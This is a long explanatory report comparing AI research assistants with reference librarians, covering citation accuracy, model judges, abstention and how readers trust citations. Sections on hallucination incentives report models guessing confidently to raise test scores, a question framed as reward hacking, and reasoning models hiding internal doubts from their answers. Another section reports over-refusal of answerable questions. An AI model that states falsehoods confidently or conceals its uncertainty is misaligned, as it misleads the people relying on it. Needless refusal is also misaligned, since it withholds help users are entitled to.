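Chaganti also tried repairing finished answers, using a separate set of shorter ones. Deleting the claims that a checker rejected raised support from 44 to 69 percent, but reduced the share of expected papers that the agent cited from 39 to 27 percent.

The first few hundred characters of a paper are mostly its title and the start of its abstract, so the gain may come from letting the model read the rest of the abstract. Chaganti did not test passages from the middle of a paper. Chaganti also cites earlier research in which replacing selected snippets with full web pages made citations worse. More text probably helps up to a point, but Chaganti tested only up to about 250 words per source. The support rate leaves out more than half of the agent's sentences because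 they had no citation.

Even so, the result is a useful warning about tools that write from abstracts. If the nurse's assistant has only the abstract of the melatonin study, its answer may leave out that the researchers thought their study was too small.

### Tools for science and medicine

Chaganti's 63 tasks came from *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a larger test used to compare whole systems. Each system wrote the related-work section, which summarizes earlier research, for a recent computer science paper and could search only arXiv. For citation precision, Patel and colleagues counted a citation as a success if it supported at least one claim in its sentence. Claim coverage, their version of citation recall, was the share of sentences whose claims were all supported by sources cited in that sentence or the ones directly before and after it.

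| Writer | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 40% | 14% |
| Search agent built on o3 | 43% | 50% |
| Search agent built on Claude Opus 4 | 70% | 76% |
| Patel and colleagues' own program, with GPT-4.1 and Claude | 94% | 90% |
| Human authors | 90% | 85% |

OpenAI's agent wrote the best-organized reports of the existing systems and included the most key facts, but its citations were among the weakest. Layout may partly explain the 14 percent figure. If an agent puts one citation at the end of a long paragraph, this test counts most of the paragraph as unsupported, while Onweller's program would check every sentence against that source.

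Patel and colleagues' program searches for papers, discards the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest before it writes. Its high scores suggest that careful selection before writing matters at least as much as the choice of model, although they also designed the test. When they switched the program from arXiv's search to a commercial web search service, its precision fell from 94 to 71 percent and its coverage from 90 to 58 percent.

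The team estimated the human scores by checking a small sample by hand. The automatic judge had scored people lower because it was given only the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited, whereas for the AI systems it was given the passages the model had used.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known check in medicine. The program breaks a chatbot's answer into statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support each one. According to a summary by Al Kalbani and colleagues, 50 to 90 percent of answers from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported.

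The figures for whole answers look much worse than the figure for statements, but they can describe the same performance. If an answer has five statements and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7⁵ = 17 percent, so 83 percent of such answers would not be fully supported. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower the 83 percent.

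Jeong's test is newer and used harder questions. Agents with access to ten biomedical databases tried to answer questions that medicine has not settled, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Of the 4,863 citations they gave, only 0.7 percent led nowhere. Among the rest, 15.9 percent led to the wrong paper according to one model judge, and 10.6 percent according to a judge from a different model family. Jeong suspects that these errors are more dangerous than invented references, because a working link gives the reader a reason to trust the claim. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and medical experts have not checked the judges' decisions.

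An AI agent can cite the right paper but report the wrong number from it. Romanov and colleagues also asked their deep research agents for the calcium-binding measurements in the papers they found. The agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and a specialist system called Edison, invented no references, but on average only 35 to 40 percent of the values they extracted were accurate. Over a third of the real papers the agents cited were behind paywalls, so the agents may often have cited papers they could not open.

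The measured rate of support can be much higher on a different test. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* reports that 2,867 of GPT-4's 3,250 references were real, and that 95.8 percent of those "effectively supported the content". Patient leaflets mostly repeat basic facts that appear on hundreds of reputable websites, so almost any good page on scars would support them. The same model would probably do worse on a question that only three papers address.

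None of these studies tested the citations of Elicit, Consensus or scite. Lau and Golder's results for Elicit cover its searching and screening, not whether its sentences match their sources. A library deciding whether to buy one of these tools would benefit from checking about 50 of the tool's citations by hand.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in Onweller's comparison. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested some of the successors in the summer of 2026. They gave each tool all 102 weather articles described earlier and asked for one supporting quotation from each article, with its page number. A program then searched the articles for the exact words.

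Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 100 quotations, all word for word and with the right page number. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, gave 101 exact quotations, 3 of them with the wrong page number. NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. Only 42 of the 94 exact ones were on the page it named.

The two coding agents can now copy text accurately, but summarizing it is harder. The same three tools wrote overviews of the 102 articles, and two weather experts rated them without knowing which tool had written each one. Average accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. The most consistent fault was overconfidence. When asked where the literature agreed, all three tools overstated the agreement. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although it had been told not to call anything a consensus unless the articles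 showed one.

The experts found errors that checking against a source wouldn't catch. One overview described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. NotebookLM also credited a quotation to a 2024 article that didn't contain it; the words came from a referee's comments on the manuscript.

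These tools were given the documents, which is easier than finding sources on the web. For reports that start with a search, the newest comparison is *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), which scored nine deep research systems on 40 tasks. On evidence, meaning the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims, ChatGPT with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude with Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini with 3.7 Flash scored 46.

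These scores combine marks for meeting set criteria with comparisons between reports, so a system's score depends partly on its competitors. The judge also checked only selected claims against their sources. The scores therefore don't measure the share of claims that the cited sources support, but they do suggest that the leading systems still differ widely in how well they back up what they write.

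### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these rates depend on a model reading the source correctly, which is the skill being tested. Several of the studies compared the model's judgments with those of people or another model, with mixed results.

In the 2024 version of the SourceCheckup study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88 percent of the time. Hirsch and colleagues' judge agreed with graduate students 76 percent of the time, which is better than it sounds because there were six labels to choose from. In CompareDR, people and the judge each picked the report with the better evidence, or called a tie, for 80 pairs of reports. They agreed on only 59 percent, the lowest figure for any of the five qualities tested, compared with 86 percent when choosing the better report overall. Evidence appears to be harder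 to judge than overall quality, perhaps because judging it requires opening the sources.

Chaganti compared two small judging models on 9,226 claims, and they agreed on 74.9 percent. Each accepted about half of the claims. Two judges who did that at random would agree about 50 percent of the time, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.749 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

For comparison, human checkers of medical quotations had an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported one. The main judge in Chaganti's study accepted a claim only if its confidence score met an adjustable threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the agent's best support rate from 67 to 49 percent, but the gain from reading more held at every threshold.

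This is a common pattern, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share a of the supported claims and wrongly accepts a share b of the unsupported ones. If the true support rate is s, the measured rate is

s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose the cited sources support 80 percent of a system's claims (s = 0.80), and the judge rejects 20 percent of supported claims (a = 0.20) and accepts 10 percent of unsupported ones (b = 0.10). The measured rate is then 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.66. A second system with a true rate of 60 percent would score 0.52. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, but it understates both rates and shrinks the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 14. The ranking can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other, for example because one cites longer documents.

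People also make mistakes, so disagreement doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and human evaluators disagreed about the references in two cancer papers. Re-checking showed that GPT-5 was wrong about one paper, but in the other it had found three irrelevant references that the evaluators had missed.

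Model judges agree more when they answer narrow questions. When Jeong had models grade whole answers on a few general qualities, two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed list of specific points for each question. A judge asked "Does the page give 7.5 percent?" will probably do better than one asked whether a paragraph is well supported.

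### Which rates can be compared

The table turns every result into a success rate, so that higher is better.

| Source | Who wrote the text | Date | Task | What counts as a success | Rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 frontier models with search | May 2026 | Web research reports | One page supports the sentence | 39–77% | Model |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q, a deep research agent | August 2026 | Web research reports | The cited sources together support the claim | 65% | Model |
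| Patel and colleagues | OpenAI's deep research agent | August 2025 | Related-work sections | The citation supports a claim in its sentence | 40% | Model |
| Patel and colleagues | Their own program | August 2025 | Related-work sections | As above | 94% | Model |
| Patel and colleagues | Human authors | August 2025 | Related-work sections | As above | 90% | People, small sample |
| Chaganti | Laptop agent | July 2026 | Accounts of earlier research | The source supports the cited claim | 45–58% | Small judging model |
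| SourceCheckup | GPT-4o with search | April 2025 | Medical questions | The sources support the statement | About 70% | Model |
| Jeong | Biomedical agents | June 2026 | Unsettled medical questions | The citation doesn't lead to the wrong paper | 84–89% | Two models |
| Baethge and Jergas | Authors of medical papers | 1984–2022 | Published papers | The quotation has no error | 83% | People |
| Baethge and Jergas | Authors of medical papers | 1984–2022 | Published papers | The quotation has no major error | 92% | People |

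The safest comparisons are between systems in the same study, such as the 11 models in Onweller's test or the two AI systems in Patel's. Chaganti used Patel's tasks with a different judge and collection of papers, so the laptop agent's 58 percent doesn't show that it cites better than OpenAI's agent. AI-Q and Onweller's models answered some questions from the same test set, but the scoring differed. AI-Q could get credit when two sources together supported a claim, and it lost credit for claims with no citation.

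Comparing AI systems with human authors is riskier. Onweller's 39 to 77 percent is hard to compare with the 83 percent for medical papers, because people produced the second figure by looking up the source and had no reason to split paragraphs mechanically. Patel's study gave both kinds of writer the same task, but people checked the human text and a model checked the program's text, so the four-point difference between the program and the human authors means very little.

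The closest match is between Jeong's agents and the major errors in medical papers. Both figures come from medicine, and both mostly count sources that don't support the claim at all. The agents' rate was 10.6 to 15.9 percent and the human authors' was 8.0. A slightly oversensitive judge could produce much of that gap. If the agents' true rate were also 8 percent, and the judge caught every bad citation but wrongly rejected 5 percent of the good ones, the measured rate would be

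0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 12.6 percent.

The agents may be nearly as careful as medical authors to cite sources that support their claims. That is a modest standard, since about one in every 12 or 13 quotations in medical papers cites a source that doesn't support the claim.

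## Saying "I don't know" and referring people on

When a search fails, a good librarian says what they searched, explains why it wasn't enough, and names a person or institution that may know more. AI models are more inclined to guess, partly because most tests developers use give no credit for "I don't know". At least one model from late 2026 guesses far less than earlier ones. But search results can still lead a model to answer a question it should have left open. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help readers only when they appear on the answers that are wrong.

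### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the school nurse asks whether children who take melatonin every night are less fertile as adults, and the librarian finds no study. A good reply would be: "I searched two medical databases for melatonin, children and fertility, and found no study that followed children into adulthood. The children's hospital has a medicines information service that takes questions from school nurses. Here is its number." Replying "There's nothing on that" would claim too much, because the librarian knows only that certain searches found nothing, and it would give the nurse nowhere else to go.

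Library workers who follow RUSA's 2023 guidelines explain their search, manage expectations about what they can do in the time available, and refer people to subject librarians, specialized libraries or community resources. RUSA's 2025 competencies give tax assistance and medical subjects as examples of needs that may fall outside a librarian's role. St. Louis Public Library's *Reference Policy* lists referrals to other organizations as part of reference service, along with help with the catalog. In Hernon and McClure's tests, however, librarians seldom offered referrals.

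### Four reasons to be unsure

"I'm not sure" can mean several things, and each calls for a different next step.

| Why the librarian is unsure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was found | No study followed the children into adulthood | A wider search, or a specialist who knows of unpublished work |
| Sources disagree | One study reports delayed puberty and another doesn't | Comparing the children, doses and length of the two studies |
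| The source is weak | The only evidence is a survey of 30 parents | A better study, or a plain warning about this one |
| The librarian may have misread it | A table could cover all the children or only those who finished the study | A second reader, such as a statistician |

A failed search is stronger evidence that no relevant study exists when the search is more sensitive. Suppose there is an even chance that one relevant study exists. If a search that would find it 90 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance that the study exists falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) = 9 percent. If the search would find it only 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 38 percent. The nurse can't tell these situations apart unless the librarian or assistant describes the search.

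Language models seem to be poor at identifying the cause of their uncertainty, according to a test cited in *EARS* (2026). *EARS*, which is about systems where one program coordinates several agents, argues that an agent should report why it stopped and what the coordinating program can do next. A nurse using a research assistant also needs to know why it stopped and what to do next.

### Why guessing pays

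*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues first explain the errors that arise when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. A fact that appears only once in the training text is a sign that many similar facts don't appear at all. They prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

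This account does not easily explain invented references, because other works, web pages and CVs usually mention a publication many times. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that models invent references instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

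The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guessing. Most tests of language models work like a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and a blank earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that always admits when it doesn't know will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Developers who choose models by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

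The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. With a penalty of L points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. By answering, a model that is 60 percent confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain and score 0. At 80 percent confidence, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

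| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalties like these are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

The *Nature* version tested a simple check on four models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply the following results, to within about a point.

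| Model | Right, wrong, no answer | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third of Claude's. But every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher with the check than without it.

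When the question included a warning of a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models abstained more often. Without the check, they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

### Objections to the scoring argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the structure of the models, so better incentives can at most limit how much of it appears in answers, and only an added component can remove it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because readers mainly care about what appears in the answers. The double-answer check is also an added component, and the new scoring would give developers a reason to use it.

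Another objection comes from a proof, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some have no available answer, but argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. In practice, the difficulty is knowing when to abstain, since a model that always abstains makes no mistakes but is useless.

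*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names both inability and incentives as causes but doesn't measure them separately. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can recall about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs.

There may be other causes too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the raters used in training, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Changing the tests wouldn't change that preference. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes Anthropic's research on a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar name switches the circuit off, sometimes even when the model lacks the requested fact. This would fit the tendency of invented references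 to name prominent researchers.

In an essay on Live Science, the academic Wei Xing argues that the remedy would make the product worse, because people want confident answers to any question and working out whether to answer takes extra computing. The double-answer check does need three steps instead of one. This objection is serious for a trivia app but weak for a research assistant, whose users would otherwise spend their own time finding the errors.

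### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions. Models should abstain when nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false assumption, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, necessary details are missing, or the user's intention is unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A reply counted as an abstention if it asked for the weight, expressed uncertainty or answered only in part.

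The results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 percent less likely to abstain when they should have, in the two models that allowed a comparison. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems, but their answers don't indicate this.

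Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made the models abstain less often, as the scoring argument predicts. This is more direct evidence than the theory alone, although it comes from a single family.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the firm Artificial Analysis. It answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. It was therefore wrong on more than a third of all the questions.

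*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported a far lower figure for an unreleased Google model on a revised version of the test. The model was wrong on at most about one question in 24, whether the 4.2 percent is a share of all the questions or only of those it didn't answer correctly. It also answered at least 45 percent correctly, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. The revision may have changed the test's difficulty, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

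Testers need a steady supply of questions that models can't have memorized. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses made-up concepts, and finds that a model's behaviour on them is a good predictor of its behaviour on rare real ones.

Chatbots can make subtler mistakes on everyday questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A librarian would avoid both mistakes by including the date and place in the answer.

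### Whether stated confidence means anything

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 should be correct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

How overconfident a model appears depends on how researchers measure its confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI model had to pick it out. Based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, its average confidence was 97 percent, but it was right only 53 percent of the time, a gap of 44 points. When the researchers instead asked for a probability for each candidate piece, the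 average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15 points.

An assistant that is right 70 percent of the time and attaches "70 percent confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell which answers to check. In the puzzle study, even the better measure of confidence was higher for a correct choice than for a wrong one only 65 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

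### What search results do to abstention

Retrieval can help a model answer questions, but it can also mislead the model into answering questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

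More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by only 2.5 points on average, while their accuracy rose by about 13 points. For most models, then, search did much more good than harm. The larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

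The models abstained only 16 to 20 percent of the time when every informative document seemed to support an answer, but 89 to 99 percent of the time when every one suggested that the question had no answer. Some of this difference may arise because the second group of questions was easier to recognize as unanswerable. Documents suggesting that a question had no answer made up only 13 to 22 percent of what the searches returned, since people mostly write about what they know. An assistant could improve its chances of finding such documents by looking for systematic reviews, which often list what nobody has studied.

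Irrelevant documents, by contrast, had little effect on abstention in tests by Xie and colleagues. When they replaced Wikipedia with a much noisier collection of web text, the models searched far more but abstained about as often (50.2 and 50.1 percent). On the live web, where some results were useful, abstention fell to 46.5 percent.

Models can also refuse too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that small models given only irrelevant documents often refused questions they could have answered correctly from memory. When they did answer, they were overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. On one set of English questions, the agreement-based measure of confidence scored 0.127 with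 no documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant.

Stronger models have been more likely to answer when they shouldn't. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the retrieved text contained the answer, but when it didn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

A model can therefore become too cautious when given plainly irrelevant pages and overconfident when given pages that look like an answer. Overconfidence is probably the greater danger for a research assistant, because search engines rank pages by how closely they match the question. A search on childhood melatonin and adult fertility will return studies of melatonin in children and studies of melatonin in fertility clinics. A model could easily combine them into an answer that neither group of studies supports.

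### How readers respond to "I'm not sure"

Small changes in wording have large effects on readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the opening of an answer affected how often people would rely on it.

| Opening words | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
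| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But people clearly treated "I'm not sure" as little better than no answer. If an assistant uses that phrase for answers that are 70 percent likely to be right, its readers will ignore answers that are mostly right.

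Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedging helps people catch mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. When people read the AI's ordinary messages without seeing the board, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. In another version, the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the move was wrong. People accepted only 36 percent of the wrong moves in that version, but still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

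That is a best case, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged those. When they hedged according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at spotting errors, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

Hedges are most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the reader checks only the hedged ones. If the assistant hedges 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, the reader catches 15 errors with 30 checks. If it hedges 30 at random, the reader catches about six. If it hedges all 100, the reader has to check everything, as if there were no hedges.

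*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that readers judged answers more accurately when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence. More detail about uncertainty doesn't always help, though. In a large experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking it on the relations between things made people click links or search the web less often, apparently because some used the markings as a substitute for checking.

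An assistant that never admits doubt may also make its users less willing to admit theirs. DoNews' *研究发现AI建议削弱人类承认“我不知道”的能力*, a machine-written news summary from July 2026, describes an experiment with questions about obscure film details, which the AI often got wrong. With AI advice, the share of participants who admitted they didn't know fell from 44 to 3 percent. Participants' accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, while their confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. A summary of this kind is weak evidence, but the effect is large enough that the experiment is worth repeating with questions the AI usually gets right.

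### When caution costs too much

An assistant that declines to answer too readily leaves good sources unused. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined even though the documents they were given contained enough information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 26 percent of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. A nurse who gets "I don't know" when the documents contain the answer may give up or turn to a chatbot that guesses.

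However, models can abstain more often with little loss of accuracy, and anyone can prompt them to do so by adding an instruction to a question. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was an acceptable response, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Adding examples of good abstention raised abstention further, to 63.4 percent, with almost the same loss of accuracy.

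The assistant should be more cautious when a wrong answer would do more harm, which the scoring rule represents with the penalty L. If a wrong film date does no harm, L is close to 0 and the assistant may as well guess. If a wrong statement about a child's medicine does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the assistant has to infer one from the question.

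The assistant can also give a partial answer. On melatonin and puberty, it could say that one small study found no delay and that nobody has published a larger one. This gives the nurse the evidence and the specific reason for doubt, which is much more useful than putting "may" in every sentence.

### Referring people to someone who knows

A good referral makes abstaining more attractive. In the scoring rule, a blank earns 0. Suppose that being sent to the right person is worth 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct answer. With a penalty of 3, answering is then better only if

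p − 3 × (1 − p) > 0.2,

so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80 percent confident, up from 75. The easier it is to reach an expert, the less reason there is to guess.

The main abstention tests don't reward referrals and therefore can't show whether assistants make useful ones. Kirichenko et al. and Xie et al. both count a bare "I don't know" as a success, so a model could get full marks without telling anyone where to go next.

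A fair test of an assistant's referrals could use questions that a library had already referred elsewhere. Librarians would check whether the service the assistant named exists, handles that kind of question and would help the person asking. A medicines information line that takes calls only from hospital doctors is no use to a school nurse. They would also check the telephone number, because an assistant can invent one as easily as a web address.

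The hard part of referring someone on is local knowledge. A librarian in the nurse's town probably knows which clinic answers the telephone, but an assistant may not know which country the nurse is in. It would need to ask where she or he is, then look up the service's current details instead of recalling them from training.

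## Checking that the answer helped

A reference librarian should finish by asking whether the person got what they needed. AI assistants mostly leave that check to their readers, who can open the cited sources but rarely do. Citations also make people trust an answer more, and many readers seem not to notice when a citation is irrelevant or broken. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, whether it came from a librarian or an AI assistant.

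### The closing question

Under RUSA's 2023 guidelines, the library worker ends by confirming that the person has the information they need, encouraging them to come back with further questions, and making sure they know every way to get in touch. *Module 2*, a training page from the Ohio Library Council, suggests closing questions such as "Does this completely answer your question?" and "Is there anything else I can help you find?"

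"Is there anything else?" sounds like an offer to start a new topic, so someone with a poor answer can truthfully say no and leave. "Does this completely answer your question?" makes it easier to admit that something is missing, because of the word "completely". Suppose a librarian gives a school nurse three studies of long-term melatonin use and asks whether they completely answer the question. The nurse checks the studies and sees that all the participants were teenagers, while the pupils are seven years old, so the librarian searches again.

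Inviting the patron to come back helps with problems that nobody could notice at the desk. The nurse may have to spend an evening reading the studies before finding out that none of them reports the dose.

Kwon and Gregory found that users of library chats were more satisfied when librarians took these steps. The Library Visit Study suggests that staff often skip them, since they asked a follow-up question in only about a third of transactions.

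### An unopened citation as an unmonitored referral

An assistant that provides a link nobody opens is much like a librarian who hands over a call number and never learns whether the book helped. A click would show that someone opened the page, but not whether it was useful.

The comparison is unfair to the assistant in one way, because a reader can open a link at once, while a library user has to find the shelf, and the book may be on loan.

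A bad citation is also harder to notice than a bad call number. A person with a call number has no answer until they find the book, so they discover the problem after wasting about ten minutes. The assistant's reader already has an answer and doesn't need to open the source, so they may never notice that the citation is bad.

### How often readers open the sources

The best figures on everyday behaviour come from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page with links to sources. People clicked on one of those sources in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an Overview.

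They also clicked on ordinary search results less often, in 8 percent of visits compared with 15 percent when there was no overview. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits, compared with 16 percent without an overview. These differences remained when the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and individual habits, but the data can't prove that the overviews caused them.

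The 1 percent figure is approximate. The team repeated the March searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may have originally seen a different page. It also matched clicks against only the first three sources, and many of the searches needed no checking. Still, correcting for all of this would have to raise the figure many times over to make source-checking look common.

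People check somewhat more when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI assistants and judge their accuracy, but didn't mention references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and students hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they mostly judged accuracy without looking at the evidence.

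### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Among those shown citations, some saw web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

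Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single citation produced nearly all of the increase in trust.

After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which leaves

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points.

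The abstract's claim that the increase held even for random citations is too strong. Each of these two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain of 0.13 could easily be luck. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

Participants checked citations on 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. People who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because people with doubts are more likely to check. Participants who looked at a random link did not rate the chatbot's next answers lower.

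A much larger experiment gives better evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI search gave to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but only some saw it with references. The references significantly increased trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and it made no difference whether they were all valid.

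The faulty versions were only slightly faulty. Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one in seven of the nine answers, and left the other two alone because Google's own references there were already bad. A reader who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people miss one bad reference among good ones, which is a realistic danger, but not that any list of links would make them trust an answer. The effect on trust was also significant for only three of the nine questions when each was analysed separately: inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI.

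### Researchers are harder to impress

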